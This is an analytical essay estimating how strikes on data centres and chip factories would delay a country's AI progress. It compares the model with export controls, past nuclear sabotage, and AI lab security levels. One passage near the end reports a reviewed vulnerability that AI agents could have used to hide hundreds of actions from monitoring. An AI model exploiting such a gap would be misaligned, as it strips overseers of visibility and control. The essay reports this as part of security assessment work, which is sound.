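Choussat varies how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks chip production, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the victim's government takes over what survives.

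| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50–90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | The leading chip and packaging plants of TSMC and SMIC | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both of the above | Peak delay not much longer, but later attacks work better |
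| Maximal | As in the medium strike, then 90 percent of each month's new compute | The longest delays |

Overall, he estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before the country would have reached superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

The result for data centres matches the simple formula. New compute arrives faster each year, so it soon replaces even a 90 percent loss. Attacking the factories delays a distant milestone more, because most of the compute that milestone needs doesn't exist yet. Choussat expects that destroying the leading plants would remove over 90 percent of new compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers escaped damage.

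A small extension of the formula shows why attacks on factories are less useful against milestones that are close. Assume that better algorithms double the value of each chip every year and that the victim gets no new chips. For a milestone three months away, the victim was expecting only about 20 percent more hardware, and better algorithms can make up for that with a delay of three to four months. For a milestone two years away, it was expecting nearly five times as much hardware, and the delay is about two years and three months. An attack on factories therefore does most to delay distant milestones, while an attack on installed chips does most to delay the nearest ones. The medium strike combines both, so it stays effective for longer than either attack alone.

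The best time for an attacker to hit chip factories is years before superintelligence, when few governments would be convinced that it was coming. By the time the evidence is strong, the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs.

In the maximal strike, if damage to the factories stops 90 percent of planned chip production and later strikes destroy 90 percent of the remaining chips, only about 1 percent of the planned chips are ever used. The delay grows steeply as the surviving share approaches zero, because losing a given number of chips slows research far more when few are left than when there are many. But the attacker would have to keep bombing for years, which Choussat notes would make it much harder to negotiate a peace.

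Even the initial attacks would be very large. Choussat conservatively estimates that there are several dozen targets, and one target may contain several buildings that the attacker has to hit separately. China would have more sites to destroy than the United States, and its forces are less able to reach them. Destroying TSMC would also hurt China's own laboratories, because they use imported or smuggled Nvidia chips. The 90 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, especially for a Chinese attack. Destroying half of the stock would cause a noticeably shorter delay.

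In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reached a similar conclusion without a numerical model. They favour international cooperation and perhaps some forms of deterrence over a race to human-level AI. But they expect deterrence to slow development rather than stop it, because algorithms and hardware will keep improving and developers will get better at spreading training across many sites.

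### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

A government can respond to a strike by taking over the country's remaining compute and giving it to the leading laboratory. In Choussat's model, the laboratory gets 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of the compute built later. It uses all of it for research and stops serving customers, who took up 37 percent of its best compute at the start. Together, these changes nearly cancel the delay from the medium strike.

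Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the leading laboratory had a quarter of the country's compute and used 63 percent of it for research, so its research used about 16 percent of the national total. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute and nothing else changed, the laboratory's research would be left with 1.6 percent of the old total. If the government instead gave that research more of the surviving compute, bringing it to 9 percent of the old total, the laboratory's research compute would fall by a little over 40 percent rather than 90.

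From then on the laboratory also receives 90 percent of the new chips, whereas without the strike it would have devoted about 16 percent of them to research. If national compute was on course to grow 2.2-fold a year and deliveries continue as planned, the laboratory has more compute for research after about six weeks than it would otherwise have had. Choussat found the same effect when the attacker hit only the supply chain. In some of those cases the attack sped up the leading laboratory, because it frightened the government into giving it far more compute. He suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could backfire on China in this way.

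This probably overstates what a government could do. The chips belong to different companies, are in different places and are of different kinds, and software written for Google's processors doesn't run on Nvidia's without changes. Scattered chips can run AI assistants or thousands of small experiments, but they are much harder to combine for one large training run. Six weeks is not long enough for the lawsuits or the technical work, which could take months. Everyone using the other 90 percent of the compute, including banks and hospitals, would also lose their service.

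The comparison also assumes that the government wouldn't have centralised compute without an attack. Choussat points out that the fears that would lead one state to strike would also lead another to nationalise its laboratories. If the victim was going to centralise within a year anyway, the strike only brought the decision forward. Most of the offset then disappears, because the right comparison is with a centralised country that still has all its chips. The offset is largest where the government would never have centralised without the attack, which is plausible for the United States and less so for China.

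### If investment falls after an attack

Choussat assumes that the victim keeps building on its original schedule. He acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for data centres that might be bombed, and says his results apply to a country that is determined to keep racing despite the damage and spends whatever it takes.

If investment fell, the delay would be longer and would shrink little for later milestones. Suppose compute was growing 2.2-fold a year and a strike destroyed 90 percent of it. A milestone due a year after the strike would slip by about five months if deliveries stayed on schedule, but by 13 months if every later delivery were half the planned size. A milestone due two years after the strike would slip by less than three months with full deliveries and by about 12 months with halved ones.

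A fall on that scale is quite possible. Epoch AI argues that even in peacetime investors prefer to expand compute in steps, waiting to see what each earns before paying for the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers didn't take the figure seriously. A burnt-out data centre would give investors another reason to wait, because it earns nothing and shows that the next one might not either.

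A government could replace private investors, as governments usually do with military production in wartime. Epoch AI thinks a state programme with enough money and political support could also build faster than companies do now, though it says there is little evidence on how much time extra spending would save. But the government would have to be convinced that AI was worth the cost while it was also paying for a war. On balance, this assumption probably makes Choussat's delays too short, especially for the weaker strikes, where he relies on new deliveries to make up for nearly all the damage.

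### Whether better algorithms can replace lost chips

A laboratory that loses chips can partly make up for the loss by using the rest more efficiently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance from the compute it has (the performance effect). A country recovering from an attack benefits from the access effect, because reaching a fixed milestone takes fewer chips each year. But it doesn't regain its lead this way if its rival can use the same algorithms on an undamaged stock of chips.

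*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculates that, with later methods and hardware, OpenAI could train a model as good as GPT-3, which it released in 2020, using 1/170 of the original computation. Losing 90 percent of a country's chips is a tenfold cut, so efficiency gains of that size would more than make up for the loss, given several years.

The same analysis warns that some of these gains might never have happened if the stock of chips hadn't been growing too.

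Losing chips slows the discovery of some algorithms more than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates advances that depend on compute from those that don't. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and developers still use it, so researchers with few chips could have discovered it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, helps small models little but large models a lot, so a laboratory that could run only small experiments might test it and reject it.

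The simple model can put rough limits on the difference. Suppose again that compute grows 2.2-fold a year, a strike removes 90 percent of it and a milestone is due in one year. Suppose also that better algorithms double the value of each chip annually. If algorithmic progress continues regardless of the strike, the delay falls from five months to about three. If it depends instead on the total computation spent on experiments since the strike, algorithms due at the end of that year arrive about six months late. The milestone is then delayed by five to six months, nearly twice as long as in the first case.

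Choussat's model ties algorithmic progress to compute, so it already includes much of this effect. The delays he estimates are too long if more of the important ideas are like layer normalisation, and too short if more are like multi-query attention, whose benefits appear only on very large clusters.

In the short run, a laboratory could also protect its next model by cutting experiments. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, based partly on new evidence that emerged after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. A laboratory could therefore lose half its research compute and still finish its planned final run. Its progress would suffer a year or two later, when the ideas from the cancelled experiments would have been ready, so its release dates might look normal for some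 time after a damaging attack.

### When AI does the research

The three-year upper limit for late attacks depends heavily on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. In Choussat's model, algorithms are by then improving so quickly that they make up for any loss of hardware, unless nearly all of it is lost.

If AI systems doing research had cut the doubling time of effective compute to two months (an assumed figure), a country that lost 90 percent of its chips would need a little over three doublings to recover, or less than seven months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that progress continues at the same speed. The AI researchers run on the same chips, so a tenth of the chips would support only a tenth as many researchers and a tenth as many experiments.

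If AI speeds up research less than Choussat assumes, strikes will cause longer delays than he estimates, because better algorithms will make up for the missing hardware more slowly and the country will have to wait for new chips. Delays would also be longer if AI systems had plenty of ideas but not enough compute to test them. If AI speeds up research more than he assumes, the delay will be shorter, unless the strike comes early enough to keep the country from reaching the phase of fast AI-driven research.

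Even a short delay could matter enormously in such a period if it put a rival in front.

### Targets the model leaves out

Choussat considers only attacks that destroy chips and the factories that make them. Including attacks on staff, power and software would mostly lengthen the delay.

The model's most important omission may be the loss of researchers. It assumes that they survive and keep working, but a government at war might evacuate them, and some might leave the country. Foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the staff at American laboratories, could find it easiest to leave. Losing researchers might also mean losing unwritten knowledge about how to run a large training cluster, though published methods would remain. Centralisation would also help a little here, because the leading laboratory could hire people from the others.

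Attacks on electricity would leave surviving chips idle. They would also weaken the government's best response, since a laboratory can't use thousands of extra chips without power. An attacker might cause the same delay by hitting fewer targets, but the effect would end when the power came back, whereas bombing destroys chips permanently.

Cyberattacks could waste the surviving compute by corrupting training runs or making a laboratory distrust its results. Choussat expects them to work mainly at the beginning, because exploiting an unknown software flaw usually reveals it. After a few serious incidents, laboratories would also disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks and screen staff more carefully. He doesn't estimate how long cyberattacks alone would delay a country, and he considers this one of the main gaps in the research.

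The model can also overstate the loss, because it counts all the compute in a destroyed data centre as lost. Chips can survive an attack on the building around them, as Yandex says its supercomputers did. If half of the chips in the bombed sites could be moved and restarted within a few months, a strike on sites holding 90 percent of compute would cause a lasting loss of only 45 percent.

Most of these corrections suggest longer delays than Choussat's for a given amount of destruction. The main exceptions are that attackers would probably destroy less than he assumes and that some chips would survive. His range of one to five years is a reasonable guide to large attacks that include the chip factories. For a strike on data centres alone, the formula and his results both suggest a delay of months.

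### Export controls

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. Lawfare describes the controls as an attempt to delay China's AI. No country has bombed a rival's AI chips to slow its research, but these controls are the longest-running test of what happens to good laboratories that can't get enough compute.

In the simple model, export controls work like a permanent cut in deliveries. If they halve the number of chips that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have bought, those laboratories fall one doubling behind where they would have been. That is a delay of about ten and a half months at a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, or between five and six months if algorithms also double the value of each chip every year. The delay stays the same as long as the cut stays at half.

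Nobody knows the real size of the cut, and even the gap in total compute is uncertain. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that this is worth one to two years. That conversion fits the assumptions used here. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 2.9 years if only hardware improves and about a year and a half if algorithms improve as well. But the factor of ten may be too high. If China has 14 percent of the world's compute, as Choussat estimates for the start of his projection, the United States can have at most about six times as much.

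Either way, Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, well below the one to two years that the compute gap alone would suggest. One explanation is that followers can copy. Astral Codex Ten notes that most advances in one country spread quickly to the other, and Chinese companies have also trained on the answers of American models. Another is that the United States uses much of its larger stock of compute to serve customers, so total compute is a poor measure of what a laboratory needs for its best model.

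Chinese laboratories say that a shortage of chips holds them back. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute and left little for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. DeepSeek also missed a planned launch in 2025 after trying to train on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies have an interest in blaming export controls for their weaknesses, but DeepSeek's explanation is more convincing than a general complaint because it is technically plausible and describes a specific weakness.

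It is much harder to say how many months the controls have cost, for several reasons.

Even without export controls, Chinese laboratories would probably have had less compute than American ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that China has no equivalent of the American boom in data-centre spending, in which companies such as Google and Microsoft are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of that difference is due to the controls, since data centres are of little use without chips. The rest comes from weaker demand and less money, but no one can observe how much a Chinese company would have bought in an open market.

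The restrictions have also had many gaps, and the rules keep changing. Nvidia legally sold weakened chips to China for much of the period. The US government reversed its policy on the H20 more than once in 2025, and that December President Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. Smugglers brought in other chips, and Chinese companies rented compute in foreign data centres. Laboratories could also use chips they had bought before each new rule, so a restriction might take a year or two to affect their models. A small lag in early 2026 may partly reflect this delay.

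The controls may also have sped up some Chinese work. They gave laboratories a strong reason to use chips efficiently and the government a reason to pay for a domestic chip industry. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China should be expected to look for other routes around the bottlenecks, rather than follow the same path as the United States and its allies, for instance by moving from older lithography machines to EUV. If one of those routes works, the controls will have delayed China in the 2020s but made it a stronger competitor afterwards. Huawei needed three years to replace the chips it had bought from TSMC, which suggests that such a recovery is possible but slow.

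The biggest difficulty in using China's experience to estimate the effect of a strike is that China has been behind throughout. A follower short of chips can save compute by learning from published research, openly available models and the leader's own products. A country that was leading when it lost its chips would have nobody to copy until its rivals caught up, so the same shortage would probably delay it more. Chinese laboratories have also had four years to adapt to restrictions that arrived in stages, and they never lost the chips they already had.

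## What past sabotage of weapons programmes achieved

Export controls slow a rival by denying it equipment. States have also tried to slow rivals' nuclear programmes by destroying equipment those rivals already had. Scientists from some of the targeted programmes have since published memoirs, so historians can compare the delay claimed at the time with what happened.

There are few cases. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for International Security, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer wrote that there had arguably been three targeted attacks on nuclear sites: the Allied raids in Norway, and Israeli air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The other main cases are Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran since June 2025.

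### Vemork

Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on natural uranium. During the Second World War, Germany got nearly all of its heavy water from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain blew up the plant's production cells and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans had the plant working again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, and Germany then gave up production there. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany.

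The Allies didn't know how far the German project had got, so they couldn't reliably estimate how much these losses delayed it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of nuclear weapons, says Germany had essentially decided not to build a bomb. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the scientists weren't serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole project employed about 1,000 people.

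By 1944 saboteurs and bombers had cut off almost all of Germany's heavy water supply, but Germany was making too little progress towards a bomb for this to delay it much. The raids probably delayed only an experimental reactor, which Germany never got working.

### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor, usually called Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun operating. France never rebuilt it.

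According to USC Dornsife, Israel claimed the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, argues that the raid caused no substantial delay, partly because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of the reactor's output varied enormously. The last column of the table is calculated by simple arithmetic.

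| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the strike | 25 kg | About 10 weeks |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians and international inspectors. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used much more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off.

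Critics replied that Iraq could have kept the inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site then, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. He is probably right that Iraq couldn't have hidden large-scale production at Osirak. But inspecting the reactor could not guarantee that Iraq wouldn't build a bomb, since inspectors missed the secret programme it ran elsewhere in the 1980s.

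The more serious criticism of the raid is that it drove Iraq to try harder. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to work on a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* cites the raid as an example of the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

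Tamsett replies that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme. He thinks the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved much harder. Reiter thinks this underestimates how far Iraq got. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to concentrate the type needed for bombs, and it planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Reiter also doubts that Iraq would have had a working bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed the reactor, because Iraqi scientists still hadn't solved several problems of bomb design.

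In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Arms Control Wonk (2005) reports that Iraqi scientists unanimously said the secret enrichment effort began in the days just after the raid. The former Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam had already ordered a bomb in December 1979, though several people who knew the programme have questioned Hamza's reliability.

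The raid can't account for all of the growth from 400 to 7,000 scientists. In 1975 Saddam had publicly called the reactor purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb, and Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, so he might have expanded the programme anyway. Jafar's return within three months is better evidence that the raid itself changed Saddam's priorities. The claim of a 10-to-15-year delay looks wrong, since Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb within ten years of the raid. It is unclear whether the raid caused a shorter delay or brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

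### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel developed, infected the control systems of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some shook themselves apart. It also showed the operators old recordings of normal readings, so the plant's managers blamed the failures on human error (Aanonsen, 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*).

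The history *A Fierce Domain* says Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz unusable, while Aanonsen cites an estimate of over 1,000. If the plant had lost 1,000 of 9,000 working machines for a year, it would have lost a ninth of its annual output, or about six weeks' production. The share lost would have been larger if many of the other machines were idle. This calculation leaves out the time Iranian engineers spent looking for the wrong cause.

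Early claims were of much longer delays. In December 2010 Ralph Langner, a German security expert who had analysed Stuxnet, told the Jerusalem Post that it had set Iran back by two years. A New York Times report in January 2011 also credited Stuxnet with delaying Iran, according to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*. In 2012 the New York Times reported that internal US government estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years.

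Several scholars doubt this. The Cato Institute quotes Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, who thinks Stuxnet produced, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". It also points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth rules out a lasting halt, but Stuxnet may still have caused a delay, since the stockpile might have grown faster without it.

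Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, studied data on the Iranian programme and concluded that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet was "circumstantial and inconclusive", and that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she argued that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed, and noted that the number of centrifuges rose after its discovery. The second point is weaker, because Iran had also been adding centrifuges before the attack.

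Six weeks of lost output fits Lindsay's view better than a two-year delay does. Apart from any delay, the attack may still have been useful to the governments behind it if it persuaded Israel not to bomb Natanz at the time.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Both countries hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

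Estimates of the delay diverged within days. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated many years, and in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, because a country could restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilt its main plants.

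On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress much the same earlier in the year. The outage at the bombed plants had therefore lasted at least 16 months, longer than some of the lower estimates. But Iran may have held back because it expected more bombing, rather than because it couldn't rebuild.

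The delay to a possible bomb is much less certain, because Iran has stopped the near-daily inspections. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the IAEA can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material. By the agency's usual measure, the highly enriched stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that this stock was still near Isfahan.

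Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never visited. Inspectors had planned to go there on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and The Times of Israel reports that they still don't know its exact location. If the plant works and Iran can reach the uranium, the delay could be much shorter than the damage to the bombed sites suggests. There is no public evidence that Iran is using the plant to make a bomb.

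### What Soviet spying saved

The Soviet Union stole secrets from the American and British bomb projects and tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. In October 1941, a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. Soviet officials did not act on it at first, partly because German troops were approaching Moscow and partly because the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, saw the report about a year later.

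Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union more valuable information. He reported a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists couldn't measure because they had no samples, and he described the plutonium bomb in detail. Soviet scientists copied that design for their first test.

History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet project between six months and two years. The Federation of American Scientists says the spies together saved it about two years, "according to some estimates". Holloway also thinks Soviet scientists would have taken longer without the intelligence, but points out that the country's strong physics community could have built a bomb anyway. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so they had to work out much of it again themselves.

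The Soviet bomb project's main shortage was uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in some way, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium.

Seizing uranium also saved time. At the end of the war Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, and Kurchatov estimated that this brought forward their first experimental reactor by a year. The bomb may have been brought forward by less, since other work could still hold up the programme. Even so, one shipment of a scarce material may have helped the programme about as much as several years of spying.

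American forecasts are a poor guide to how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, nearly four years after the actual date. Crediting espionage with the whole difference would give a saving far above historians' estimates. The forecasters had also misjudged Soviet determination. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his first priority and spared no expense, even though the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people.

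### Why the effects are so hard to predict

Early estimates of delay depend on what the victim would have achieved without the attack, which the attacker often doesn't know. Israel overestimated Osirak's value to a weapons programme, and the Allies didn't know that Germany had no serious bomb project. Politicians who ordered an attack also have an interest in exaggerating its results. The delays claimed for the Osirak strike and Stuxnet look too high in hindsight. The strikes on Iran may be an exception, since the shortest early estimates already look too low for the bombed plants.

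Another source of error, according to Gordin, was that American officials who predicted a Soviet bomb in "five years" could mean a working reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal, so similar numbers referred to different milestones. The estimates for Iran have the same problem.

The length of the delay also depends on what the victim can rebuild. Iran made its own centrifuges and could replace the ones Stuxnet broke. Iraq couldn't replace its French reactor without France, so it had to learn a different technology. An article in International Security argues that a state with advanced nuclear skills recovers faster than one that has only begun research. It adds that an attack would probably discourage a beginner more, because rebuilding would be expensive and suppliers would be hard to find.

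In the case of Iran's advanced programme, the brief warned in 2011 that an attack could speed up the country's pursuit of a bomb. The inspectors have seen no rebuilding, which counts against that prediction, though they could easily miss a small secret effort. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, quoted by TRT World, expects such attacks to provoke a surge of nationalism among the target country's scientists. This seems to have happened in Iraq, but scientists' enthusiasm matters less if bombers can return whenever the country starts building.

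A state can also retaliate with sabotage of its own. Iran made cyberattacks a priority after Stuxnet, and in 2012 malware that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack did nothing to restore Natanz, but it extended the harm from the sabotage to a country friendly to the United States.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear weapons programme usually has one owner, but several companies compete at the frontier of AI, so the loss of one company's data centre would not stop the others. TSMC and ASML are more like Vemork because a whole field depends on them as suppliers.

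AI laboratories can also buy most of what they lose. Iraq needed France's consent to rebuild Osirak and didn't get it. An American laboratory could order new chips as long as the chip factories were still running, but a Russian or Chinese one subject to export controls would be more like Iraq. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how long countries with different starting points would need to make their own chips or build a data centre. Without an answer, an attacker could misjudge an AI laboratory's ability to recover as badly as Israel misjudged Iraq's.

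The comparison with AI is weaker still because software can be copied. Germany lost the heavy water aboard the ferry from Vemork when it sank, but an AI laboratory can keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere. Copies help less against hidden sabotage, and the laboratory may also waste time blaming the wrong cause, as the managers at Natanz did.

Theft is also more valuable than it was to the Soviet Union, because model weights can be copied. Fuchs supplied a design, but Soviet workers still had to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Stolen weights are a finished product, though stolen research methods are more like Fuchs's information.

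AI also advances faster than nuclear weapons technology, so even a short delay could matter a good deal to a laboratory in a close race. A model that arrives two years late may be far behind its rivals, while a bomb built two years late is about as destructive as one built on time. But fast growth in computing power also helps the victim recover. OpenAI's compute has recently doubled in ten or eleven months, while Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium doubled about every 18 months between 2008 and 2013. A laboratory that replaces lost chips a year later can also buy better ones, whereas Iran mostly replaced its broken centrifuges with more of the same type.

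An attack might provoke less extra effort from AI companies than the Osirak raid provoked from Iraq. Saddam could multiply his programme many times over because it started small, but the largest American technology companies already spend huge sums. The government would probably make the bigger difference, if it took over the surviving chips. A divided democracy would find it harder to mobilise in this way than Saddam, who could release a physicist from prison and put him to work on a bomb.

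## What protection and recovery cost in time

Security takes up researchers' time and computing power even if nobody attacks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their most advanced training to improve their defences, though neither had reported any foreign sabotage. A pause like this delays a laboratory once, by a few weeks, but a rule that slows every researcher can eventually cause a longer delay because the lost time keeps adding up.

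### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), provides the usual scale for a laboratory's defences. It sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for preventing the theft of weights, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. The report draws heavily on interviews with about 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry.

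| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
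| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; audited hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of defence |

A leading state group can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but gives top priority to only a handful. A laboratory at SL4 should therefore be safe from such a group's standard operations, but not from its top-priority ones.

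RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its specialists largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, a laboratory would gain little from the extra effort of reaching SL5.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say they want to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could have it running within six months of deciding to. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Their draft concentrates on buildings, chip features and other things that take years to prepare. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with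 a budget of up to $1 billion.

### Where the laboratories stand

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in the *Security* talk in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She called this her own estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels.

The companies' 2026 accounts describe security measures but don't state which security level the companies meet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promises stronger encryption and protection of weights for its most capable models. These measures resemble parts of SL3 and SL4,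 but the accounts don't show that they would stop a state.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that assess AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

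The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports an older problem. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. No court has ruled on the charge, and OpenAI says its recent actions show that its security programme is working. If the charge is true, Alfozan was the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop.

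### How each measure slows research

Limiting access to the weights protects against insiders and against hackers who steal an employee's password. Some of RAND's specialists wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A laboratory can limit access with less disruption to staff's work by letting them run the model through software that prevents copying. This helps less with research that changes the model or studies its inner workings. The SL5 draft requires all code that runs alongside the most sensitive weights to be tested and cryptographically signed first. A researcher who normally tries three versions of a program a day could try only one if each had to wait overnight for approval.

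A hacker needs an insider or a tampered component to get into a network with no outside connections. The laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to leak. Researchers could still question the model easily, because the same link could carry over 150,000 words of text a second.

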